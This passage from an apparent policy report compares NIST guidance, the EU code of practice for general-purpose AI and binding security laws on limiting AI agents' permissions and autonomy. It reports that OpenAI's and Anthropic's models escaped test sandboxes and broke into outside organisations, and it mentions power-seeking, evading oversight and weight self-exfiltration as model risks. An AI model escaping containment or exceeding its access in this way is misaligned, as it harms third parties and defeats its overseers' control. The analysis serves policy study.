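NIST gives two limits on the profile's scope that might explain these omissions. It left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems, and it concentrated on four topics that its public working group had considered: governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents. The second limit is the better explanation. NIST itself wrote that researchers had already used prompt injection to steal data and run malicious code on a machine, so that risk was not speculative. Restricting a system's access,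 however, was not one of the four topics, while the profile has dozens of suggestions about the origin of content, which was one of them.

### A list of attacks and a profile for cybersecurity

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, classifies attacks on AI systems by features such as the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. Each attack has an identifier so that people writing other guidance can refer to it precisely. NIST released the current final edition on 24 March 2025, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*. That edition covers agents briefly, noting that an attacker who hijacks one can use its tools to run code or steal data.

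A taxonomy of attacks can cover only part of what OWASP means by excessive agency, because OWASP's definition also includes damage that no attacker caused. If an assistant deletes a user's files, the definition applies whether an attacker's email made it do so or it misunderstood the user, but the taxonomy includes only the deletion caused by the email.

The taxonomy may also be a source of NIST vocabulary in OWASP's list for agents. Its lead author, Apostol Vassilev, was one of the list's reviewers, and the 2025 edition came out nine months before the list.

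NIST has since given agents much more attention. Its draft of the next edition, released on 9 November 2026, focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them (NIST, 2026). The draft adds an index of attacks on agents and is open for public comment until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) describes its purpose as establishing a common language for other standards and practice guides.

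*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is more directly about defending systems. The preliminary draft, published in December 2025, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risks, to three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The risk of an agent having too much access falls mainly under the first, which covers the problems that arise when an organisation connects AI to its other systems.

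This profile has a better starting point than the one for generative AI, because the Cybersecurity Framework's desired outcomes already include managing access permissions according to least privilege. The profile therefore only has to explain how that rule applies to AI. But an outcome is less specific than a control, because it describes the result an organisation should aim for and leaves the method open.

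Practitioners could also influence the text directly during drafting. Megas and colleagues asked readers which outside guidelines and standards the profile should cite, and why. Anyone could have proposed OWASP's lists before comments closed on 30 January 2026. If NIST adds them, the citation will show that it accepted OWASP as a useful reference, but not necessarily that it took a particular safeguard from OWASP.

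### Least privilege and least functionality as controls

SP 800-53 contains two controls that correspond closely to OWASP's first two root causes. AC-6, the least-privilege control, requires an organisation to give users, and processes acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. An AI agent that works for an employee is a process acting for a user, so the control covers it as written. Under AC-6, the mailbox assistant would have a read-only account.

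CM-7, the control on least functionality, requires an organisation to configure a system to provide only the capabilities it has identified as essential. The organisation must also prohibit or restrict functions, software and services that it has listed as unnecessary or risky. Administrators traditionally apply the control by turning off network services that a server doesn't need. For the assistant, it would mean a mail tool without a send function.

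Least privilege and least functionality were both in NIST's catalogue long before OWASP wrote about agents. An agent overlay that used both controls would therefore not be evidence that NIST borrowed from OWASP, even though OWASP also treats functionality and permissions separately.

Both controls share the UK code's weakness, because the organisation itself decides what the agent needs. However, CM-7 has the advantage of requiring the organisation to specify the essential capabilities. An assessor may not be able to say that this list is too long, but can identify functions the agent has that aren't on it.

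Neither control limits autonomy, so an agent meant to delete old records could still delete the wrong ones without anyone's approval. The catalogue's closest safeguard, an optional addition to control AC-3, requires two authorised people to approve certain actions. NIST could adapt this so that an agent's request takes effect only after a person approves it.

### What an overlay adds

A control overlay is a selection of controls from a general catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. An overlay for AI systems saves each organisation from working out for itself which controls matter most and what they mean for those systems. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* attributes the project to feedback from a workshop on the Cyber AI Profile, after which NIST decided to write guidelines focused on implementation.

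In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers (NIST, 2025). The news site ExecutiveGov reported that one of NIST's examples of an agent was an office assistant that can create calendar entries.

An annotated outline that NIST (2026) prepared for a January workshop gives the most detailed indication of what the overlays will look like. It covers predictive AI, such as models that forecast when a machine will need maintenance or screen job applicants. NIST starts with the attacks in its 2025 taxonomy, selects controls that address them, and adapts those controls to the system. It assumes that the organisation already applies the standard set of controls for systems where a security failure would cause moderate harm.

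NIST can adapt a control in three ways. It can change the requirement, recommend a value that the control leaves open, or explain how the control applies to AI. NIST adds an explanation to all eleven sample controls in the outline, but does not change any of their requirements. It recommends a value only for the control on vulnerability scanning, which organisations should do when they deploy the system, after significant changes, and at intervals that depend on the risk. The explanations could help an assessor interpret a control, but they do not make the test stricter.

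Least privilege is one of the eleven. NIST applies it to people and to "non-human identities", such as AI agents. It says organisations should identify the minimum access that users, services and models need. They should also consider giving services their own identities and restricting each service account to particular data and computing resources. NIST expects the necessary permissions to change over the system's life.

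This establishes that AC-6 covers agents, but it doesn't explain how to choose an agent's permissions. NIST's first concern, according to its stated purpose, is to make the model available only to authorised people, whereas OWASP is concerned with what the model can access.

Least functionality (CM-7) is not among the eleven samples or the further controls that NIST proposes to include, though NIST says that its list is incomplete. NIST may have left it out because a predictive model usually produces a forecast or a score instead of choosing among tools, and so has little use for the control. This is more likely than NIST omitting CM-7 because the standard set already contains it, since that set also contains AC-6, which NIST chose to adapt. The omission would be much more serious in an overlay for agents.

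The calendar assistant shows what an agent overlay could add. For AC-6, NIST could explain that the assistant's account should be allowed to create entries in its user's calendar but not read everyone else's. For CM-7, it could recommend that the organisation list the permitted functions of each tool, including "create an entry" but not "delete a calendar". It could also fill in a blank by recommending a new review whenever someone connects another tool. An assessor could check each recommendation against the assistant's settings. None appears in NIST's plans so far, but all fit the format NIST has proposed.

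Starting from a taxonomy of attacks would lead NIST to controls that stop an attacker, but the agent overlay could then give less weight to controls that limit mistakes. Narrow permissions help in both cases. Requiring approval before an irreversible action may be most useful when there is no attacker and the agent has misunderstood its instructions.

### Super Intelligence, and no agent overlay

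On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) the Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). It did so in response to a 29 September executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which told federal departments and agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". NIST did not alter documents it had already issued, so anyone following the project has to search for both names.

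The project still covers ordinary predictive models, such as the one that screens job applicants, so the new term does not refer to more capable systems. The abbreviation may also confuse readers of the catalogue, where "SI" already stands for system and information integrity, as in SI-4, a control on monitoring.

NIST still plans overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents, according to its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The page, last updated on 20 October 2026, has no text for either. The only overlay document available to download is the January outline for predictive AI.

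In that outline, NIST combined the two agent overlays into one volume, IR 8605D, the last in a series of five. It planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes, an overview and the predictive overlay, by the end of June 2026. Neither draft is on the project page. NIST planned to release drafts of the other volumes during 2026 and 2027 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The agent volume could therefore be the last to appear, although limits on tools and permissions matter most for agents.

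A finished agent overlay would make the rules on permissions more precise, but publishing it would not by itself oblige anyone to follow them. NIST has said organisations may adopt as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

### Agent identity and standards

NIST has made more visible progress on identity, which least privilege depends on. If an agent shares an account with other programs, nobody can narrow its permissions without affecting theirs. The agent needs its own identity before the organisation can decide what that identity may do, a step called authorization.

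In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence released a concept paper proposing a project on identity and authorization for software and AI agents, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Pillsbury also reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) planned listening sessions with people in finance, health care and education. CAISI wanted to learn what made it difficult to use agents in practice so it could decide which standards and guidance to work on.

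CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative the same month. *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents communicate, and research on agent security and identity.

In NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, CAISI says it wants agents to be secure, widely adopted and able to work smoothly with other systems. These aims can support one another, because companies may be more willing to deploy agents they can control. But a common protocol also makes it easier to connect an agent to another tool. Each connection can expand what the agent can do, so limits on permissions become more important as more systems adopt the protocols.

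Since the summer, NIST has continued this work mainly through blog posts. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued in August that agents need a strong identity foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, followed in late October. NIST also joined CISA and the NSA in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents go wrong, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). These publications advise organisations but do not provide controls for an assessor to check, as an agent overlay would.

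### What companies and researchers asked NIST to do

In January 2026, before most of this work began, NIST published a request for information on securing AI agents. NIST asked about threats, security practices, ways to assess agents, and ways to limit and monitor the environments in which they operate. The written responses are useful evidence of what practitioners wanted from NIST.

Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarised the responses in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. They counted more than 80 substantive comments from March 2026 and linked to filings from about 70 organisations. Most were companies or trade associations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The others included universities, research groups and a state privacy regulator. OWASP was not listed.

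Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary is careful but not statistical. They do not explain how they decided which comments were substantive or how they classified the requests. The docket numbers in their links run as high as 535, which suggests that they set many submissions aside. They also give no totals. They write that "almost everyone" wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks, but name six organisations as examples. The summary can therefore show which requests came up repeatedly, but not what share of respondents made each one.

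The requests they found most often overlap considerably with OWASP's advice.

| Repeated request | Closest advice from OWASP |
|---|---|
| A profile or overlay for agents | None |
| A layer outside the model that enforces policy the same way every time | Have the receiving systems check every request |
| An identity and narrowly limited credentials for each agent | Use the identity of the person the agent works for, with narrow rights |
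| Least privilege for tools, interfaces and running code | Minimise tools, functions and permissions |
| Monitoring during operation, with a way to undo actions | Log and monitor actions, to limit the damage |
| More human oversight where the risk is higher | Have a person approve high-impact actions |
| Standard methods of evaluation | None |

Respondents gave practical reasons for wanting enforcement outside the model. Two research groups, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited attacks that adapted to a model's defences and got past them more than 90 per cent of the time. Boston Consulting Group wrote that security now depends on what a system may execute, rather than on what a model can generate, as it did before. Docusign, which sells contract-signing software, argued for human approval using the example of an agent that renews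 a million-dollar contract without a checkpoint.

Wallsten and Oh Lam found seven frameworks or groups of frameworks across the filings, including OWASP's lists. Four of the others came from NIST: its AI risk framework, SP 800-53, and its guides to secure software development and zero trust. The remaining two were MITRE ATLAS and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. By their account, NIST's request referred respondents to its own publications and not to OWASP's, so respondents seem to have introduced OWASP's lists themselves.

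This shows that OWASP's work reached NIST through people who use it, but the overlap in the table is weaker evidence of OWASP's influence. Respondents could have taken least privilege from SP 800-53, which NIST had pointed them to. NIST also asked specifically about limiting the environments in which agents operate, which invited answers about access. Until NIST publishes an agent overlay, nobody can tell which requests it accepted.

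Commercial interest also explains some of the requests. Okta, which sells identity software, asked for agents to be "first-class digital identities". Cognition, which makes a coding agent, wanted agents to run in virtual machines, each with its own operating system, instead of containers, which share an operating system's core. Its technical reason is sound, since an agent could escape its container by exploiting a flaw in the shared core. But a company may also gain if NIST recommends the design it already uses. Wallsten and Oh Lam think no single firm could dominate the standards at present, because the respondents work on many different parts of agent systems. They see identity as the most likely exception, since every other firm would have to build on whichever design NIST chose.

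Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that the federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that causes harm while using access it was authorised to have. Narrow permissions do not solve this problem. A payroll agent could pay the wrong person without a break-in and without exceeding its permissions, so a rule that covers only unauthorised access would not cover the loss.

Nine groups, most of them trade associations, urged NIST to keep its guidance voluntary, risk-based and non-prescriptive. They included the Consumer Technology Association, the software industry group BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI). ACT, which represents app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small firms. That concern is reasonable for monitoring and testing, which can be expensive, but less convincing for permissions,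 since a small developer can often give an agent a read-only account at little cost.

ITI and the telecoms group USTelecom were also among the organisations that wanted NIST to add overlays or profiles for agents. The two positions are compatible because a detailed overlay describes good practice, and companies can depart from it where it doesn't suit them as long as it is voluntary. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, these groups would accept more precision but not more obligation. Wallsten and Oh Lam report no filing that asked NIST for binding rules, but NIST mainly writes guidance and standards, so organisations that wanted a new law had reason to ask elsewhere.

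Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that a voluntary standard would remain optional in practice. They expect courts to use a NIST standard as a measure of reasonable care in negligence cases, federal buyers to include it in their requirements, and insurers to consider it when deciding whom to cover. They offer no example involving agents, but their prediction is plausible for an overlay with specific controls, because a court or an insurer could compare an agent's settings with the text. The Generative AI Profile would be much less useful to them because it contains no instruction to limit an agent's permissions.

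## Autonomy and tool access in the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight than the guidance from NIST, Singapore or the Five Eyes agencies, because companies can use it to show that they comply with a binding law, the AI Act. But it does not limit what a customer's agent may access. The code is written for companies that develop models, and it treats tools and autonomy mainly as features that could make a model dangerous.

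### Why autonomy has a different meaning

The code came out on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The chapter on safety and security is only for the few providers whose models pose "systemic risk". The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread widely through the products that use those models.

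*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four systemic risks that signatories to its safety chapter must assess. A model might help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, enable large-scale cyberattacks, or manipulate large numbers of people. The fourth risk is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An office agent that deletes the wrong files would not normally fit any of these.

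The code's safety chapter is for providers of models "and not AI systems". A system is the product someone builds around a model, with tools, accounts and instructions. OWASP's advice is for people who build systems and can decide, for instance, whether a person must approve each password reset. The company that trained the model doesn't make that decision and may never hear of it, but it can test how much the model can do without help. In the chapter, autonomy is therefore mostly a capability of the model, listed with abilities such as long-term planning and self-replication.

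An application's autonomy can differ widely from the capability of its model. A helpdesk agent that needs approval for every step has little autonomy, even if its model could work unaided for days. An agent with a much weaker model can wipe a database if it runs unsupervised with an administrator's account. OWASP's definition covers the agent with the weaker model, but someone assessing the model alone would probably find nothing alarming.

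Assessing the model itself is useful because a very capable model may get past the limits around it, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face incident. A test of the models' hacking ability could reveal that danger, which a review of the permissions OpenAI had granted might have missed.

The chapter also covers a model's "propensities", such as tendencies to seek power, resist changes to its goals and disregard the law. OWASP's definition of excessive agency doesn't include such tendencies.

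### Where tools, agents and oversight appear

Samwald and colleagues mention tools, autonomy and oversight mostly when they list what could make a model dangerous.

| Subject | Sources of risk to assess | Mitigations offered as examples | Limits on access to model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The ability to operate autonomously; the "degree of model autonomy"; autonomous creation of other AI systems | None | None |
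| Tool access | The ability to use tools; access to tools, computing power or physical systems; tools provided in tests or added later | None | None |
| Human oversight | The ability to evade it; deception that evades it; the level of oversight | None | None |
| AI agents | None by name | Techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents" | None by name, but AI models count as possible insider threats |
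| Least privilege | None | None | Never named, but only required people and software may have access |

The code counts both a model's ability to use tools and its access to them as sources of risk. A model may be able to operate a payment tool that nobody has connected to it, and the danger grows once someone does. Samwald and colleagues make the same distinction for autonomy. Besides the ability to operate autonomously, they list the "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)", which is close to what Singapore's IMDA means by autonomy. The drafters therefore knew that autonomy can be a setting of the application, and they asked providers to consider it when identifying risks, but they did not say how much autonomy is too much.

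The chapter can call for more access during testing. Signatories commit to testing a model with tools and supporting software that match its expected use, because a model without them might appear harmless. Testers should also have adequate access to the model, which can include the version with the fewest safety measures. Both measures are sound practice for discovering what a model can do, but they make the test more dangerous. For example, OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test from which its models escaped.

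Connecting a model to more tools can also oblige a signatory to reassess it. Before releasing a model, each signatory sends the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report justifying why the risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report if something materially undermines that justification, and the code lists "access to additional tools" as an example. The signatory may still add the tools if it concludes that the risks remain acceptable.

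The chapter gives eight examples of safety measures. Most change the model or control who can use it, for example by cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse some requests, or releasing it first to vetted users. The only example that mentions agents aims to make groups of them safer by providing ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. These could help investigators trace an agent's actions, but they would not remove a delete function from its tools.

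Two of the other examples could limit an agent's actions indirectly. Providers can filter a model's outputs, which could block a request to delete a file, but they often can't tell whether the customer wanted the file deleted. Providers can also offer other companies tools for reducing risk. These might include a feature that pauses an agent until someone approves its next step, though the customer could leave it off.

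The strictest access rules protect the model's weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the provider's safeguards. Signatories commit to authorise access to unreleased weights only for people and software that need it, and to check those authorisations at least every six months. This is the principle of least privilege, though the code doesn't use the term. The commitment could restrict an AI agent that does research inside the provider's company, since the agent is software and Samwald and colleagues count AI models among possible insider threats. Providers should also run models in sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights elsewhere.

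These security measures are more binding than the examples of safety measures. A provider that departs from one must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it to the AI Office. However, the rules do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, or to weights the provider has published.

None of these passages caps an agent's permissions on a customer's systems. The closest equivalent would be a restriction that the provider chose after its own risk assessment. Signatories commit to releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and they may restrict its use to make them so. For example, a provider could decide that the risks are acceptable only if the model has no direct access to power stations, and forbid such access in its terms of use. That restriction would address systemic risk rather than the ordinary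 losses that concern OWASP.

There is no evidence that the drafters borrowed from OWASP. The chapter does not use the term "excessive agency" or mention OWASP, and the outside security guidance it names is a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights. The chapter lists tool access and oversight separately, as OWASP does with functionality and autonomy. But they are only two of the thirteen circumstances it lists, which also include the number of users and the vulnerability of society, and it has no category for permissions.

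### An acceptable model with an administrator's account

Suppose a provider tests its model, finds the systemic risks acceptable and puts the model on the market. A wholesaler uses it to build an agent that tells staff what is in stock. The agent only needs to read one table, but the wholesaler connects it to the database through an administrator's account and lets it run unsupervised. The model then misreads a question and deletes the company's orders.

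In OWASP's terms, the agent had excessive permissions, excessive autonomy and perhaps excessive functionality. A read-only account would have prevented the loss. The wholesaler, however, has not signed the code and has no duties under it.

Before release, the provider has to test the model with the tools it expects customers to connect, which would probably include databases. It also has to explain to the AI Office how it assumed customers would use the model, and under what conditions its justification would no longer hold. A careful provider might anticipate that some customers will grant too much access. But it tests for systemic risks, and the loss of one wholesaler's orders is too small to count as one.

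After release, the provider has to monitor how the model performs. Samwald and colleagues suggest collecting users' feedback, watching public forums and recording breaches of the terms of use. The provider also has to keep a description of how the model fits into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". The provider does not have to inspect the wholesaler's account settings, and would probably learn of them only if the wholesaler complained.

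If the provider did hear about the deletion, it might have to file a report. Signatories commit to reporting incidents in which their model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to serious harm to property. They must do so within 15 days of learning of that involvement. Lost order records may or may not count as serious harm to property. A report would have to describe the chain of events, so it should mention the administrator's account. The provider would then analyse what led the model to produce the harmful output and say what it intended to do. None of this would require the wholesaler to narrow the agent's access.

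The model provider's duties are heavier if the customer runs a power grid. Access to critical infrastructure is one of the listed sources of risk, so the provider should consider it from the start. If its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of the grid, the provider would have two days to report it. The provider would also have to reconsider whether the model's risks were acceptable, and might restrict or withdraw the model. The grid operator could still give another company's agent an administrator account.

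A provider that sells its own agent has to monitor the model as part of that product and knows which tools it has connected, so it can less easily claim ignorance. The company with duties under the code is then also the one that can narrow the agent's access. The code still lets the provider decide how much access to give the agent, subject to the general requirement that its safety measures be "appropriate".

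The word "appropriate" could make the code stricter over time. According to the chapter's recitals, appropriate measures will often have to match the state of the art. If the leading developers began to treat permission limits as standard protection against a systemic risk, a provider that left them out would have trouble defending its agent. This argument is weak for the wholesaler's agent, because the provider does not control the account and the risk is not systemic.

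Dividing responsibility this way is defensible because the wholesaler knows what its agent is for, and a provider would need intrusive access to customers' systems to check every customer's permissions. But the division protects people only if someone other than the provider holds the customer to a standard. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems might do so for some uses, but the EU has postponed them until at least December 2027.

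### What signing the code commits a company to

The AI Act sets the binding duties, which have applied to providers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires all of these providers to document their models for the authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

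Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover Article 53, and its safety chapter covers Article 55. A company that does not sign must still obey both articles and show compliance in some other way.

When it invited companies to sign the code, the European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. However, Samwald and colleagues write that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

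The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list.

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that officials may also question a company's staff and order changes to systems that fall short.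 *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models as €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office has a small staff for this work. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Outsiders can also report problems through two channels the Commission has opened, one for whistleblowers and one for companies that want to report the provider of a model they build on.

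On Abbott and colleagues' scale, Article 55 resembles the early European competition rules, with high obligation, high delegation and low precision. The code makes some of the procedure more precise, for example by setting deadlines for incident reports, but it contains no rule on agent permissions. The AI Office would therefore have to argue from the general duty to reduce risk if it thought a provider had created a systemic risk by giving its own agent too much access.

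### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns agents that left their test environments. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, and Anthropic announced on 31 July that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. Both companies informed EU officials.

OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August. It had seen models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a report by the technology site The Next Web (Constantin, 2026). The code treats near misses as possible grounds for a company to review its whole approach to managing risk. An escape that has not yet harmed anyone is arguably a near miss, so OpenAI may have had reason for such a review almost two months before the breach became public.

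By mid-October the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". The security questions include whether providers run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

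The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December 2026. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Officials also wanted to know whether the agents had reached any organisations in the EU.

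The likely legal basis is Article 55's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers have questioned whether the duty covers the incidents, because the Act exempts research and both happened during testing.

Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, explains how the exemption might work. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and the Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market. On that reading, Article 55 does not cover a prototype that never leaves the laboratory, however dangerous it is. OpenAI was testing an internal prototype alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, so the exemption could apply to the prototype but not to Sol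 if Sol was already on sale.

The code supports a broader reading. Its signatories, who include both companies, recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development before release. They also commit to continuing development only while the risks are acceptable. It would be inconsistent for a company to promise this and then argue that nobody may ask what happened during development. Still, a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to models that the Act excludes. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could connect the failure to a model already on the market, or to one the company later released.

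The duty to report incidents is also uncertain, because the Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but does not make clear how serious an incident has to be. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it does not settle what counts as serious either. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach under the Act, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the requirement. In the separate RubyGems case, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but filed no formal incident report.

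A decision against either company would clarify the rules for containment during tests more than the rules for permissions in everyday use. The AI Office might decide that a sandbox was too weak, or that a company should have stopped a test after the first escape. The wholesaler could not learn from either finding whether its stock agent may use an administrator's account.

### Commission guidance on agents

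The European Commission can publish guidelines on how it interprets the AI Act, but none of the seven guidance documents it highlighted when enforcement began mentions agents in its title, although some may discuss them. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) links to the documents, which cover prohibited practices, general-purpose models, summaries of training data, AI-generated content, transparency, and the classification of high-risk systems.

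The announcement mentions agents once, as products that companies can build with general-purpose models. It also says the rules for the most advanced models address the risk of "AI acting outside human control". This risk again concerns what a model might do, and the Commission makes the model's provider responsible for it. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that providers build on their own models, but the rules it now enforces for those systems concern transparency and prohibited practices, such as harmful manipulation. A provider's agent could comply with both sets of rules and still have permission to delete all of its user's files.

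## Binding rules that reach an agent's access

Several binding laws already require organisations to limit access to what a job needs. These laws cover an AI agent's account much like any other, though their drafters mostly had staff and ordinary software in mind. Newer AI laws tend to regulate other things, such as how companies test powerful models. China has the closest thing to a binding access rule written for agents, but it depends on whether an app's developer has agreed to the access rather than whether the task requires it.

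### Security law that covers every account

NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53, binds US federal agencies through two other texts. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes each agency head responsible for protecting the agency's information systems, including those that contractors run on its behalf. FIPS 200, a mandatory federal standard, directs agencies to select their controls from SP 800-53.

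The controls that apply to an agent depend on the system it works in. Agencies rate each system low, moderate or high according to the harm a security failure could cause. The standard set of controls includes least functionality at all three levels, but includes least privilege (AC-6) only at moderate and high. An agency could therefore give an agent needlessly broad permissions on a low-impact system without departing from the standard set. Agencies may also drop or replace a control if they record their reasons.

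The government enforces these rules internally. A senior official must authorise each system before it operates and can refuse if an agent's account has too much access. Inspectors general also evaluate every agency's security each year. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, obligation is high and delegation is fairly high. Precision is moderate because the agency itself decides which tasks to give the agent.

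Companies that sell to the government accept similar rules in their contracts. The basic safeguarding clause in federal contracts requires them to limit access to authorised users and "processes acting on behalf of authorized users", which include an agent that works for an employee. They must also limit access to the kinds of transaction those users may carry out. Defence contractors that handle controlled unclassified information must also meet NIST's SP 800-171, a shorter set of requirements that includes least privilege.

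Failing to meet these terms can cost a contractor money. In March 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. The Justice Department alleged that the company had not fully implemented NIST's controls and had reported a much better security score than it had earned. The case did not involve AI, but a contractor that misreported how it restricts its agents' access would run the same risk.

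Two EU regulations that apply directly in every member state use the term "least privilege". One of them, Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, sets detailed rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the digital security of banks, insurers and other financial firms. Article 21 requires a firm to assign access rights according to "need-to-know, need-to-use and least privilege principles". The firm must update those rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions.

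Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 does the same for part of the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general law on cybersecurity. It applies to cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and some other digital businesses. They must assign and revoke access rights on the principles of "need-to-know, least privilege and separation of duties".

The NIS2 regulation fits agents better than DORA's because it requires a company's access policy to address access by network and information systems as well as by people. DORA's identity rules were written with staff in mind, each of whom must have a unique identity, and don't specify how a bank should identify software that chooses its own actions. But Article 21 concerns rights to the bank's systems in general, so a bank would struggle to argue that an agent's account falls outside it.

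Both regulations bind the organisation that deploys the agent, whereas the EU's code of practice does not. If the wholesaler with the stock agent were a large online marketplace, giving the agent an administrator's account to read one table would breach the NIS2 regulation, and a supervisor could act before anything went wrong. For the most important entities under NIS2, member states must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

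These rules are high on obligation and delegation but uneven in precision. A supervisor can quickly check the date of the last review, but deciding whether the agent needs each access right takes the same judgement as it does under the voluntary UK code.

They also contain little about autonomy. A bank's payment agent may need the right to pay, and nothing in Article 21 requires a person to confirm each transfer. Separation of duties helps somewhat, because DORA's regulation requires firms to avoid combinations of rights that someone could use to get round controls. The same agent should therefore not be able both to add a new supplier and to pay it. Splitting those rights between two agents would satisfy the rule, but an attacker might deceive both.

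There is no sign that the American or European drafters took any of this from OWASP. Their texts contain neither the term "excessive agency" nor a separate test for an agent's tools.

### Australia's reference to OWASP's list

One Australian rule does bring in OWASP's category. The Australian Signals Directorate publishes and regularly revises the Information Security Manual, a catalogue of controls for government systems. An older control in the manual limits privileged access to what "users and services" need for their duties, and an agent's account can reasonably count as a service. A control added in 2024 calls on developers of language-model applications to mitigate the risks in OWASP's Top 10 for those applications.

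Excessive agency is one of the ten risks on OWASP's list, so a department that builds an agent is supposed to deal with it. The rule adopts the category by citing the list, and no other rule in force discussed here refers to the category so directly.

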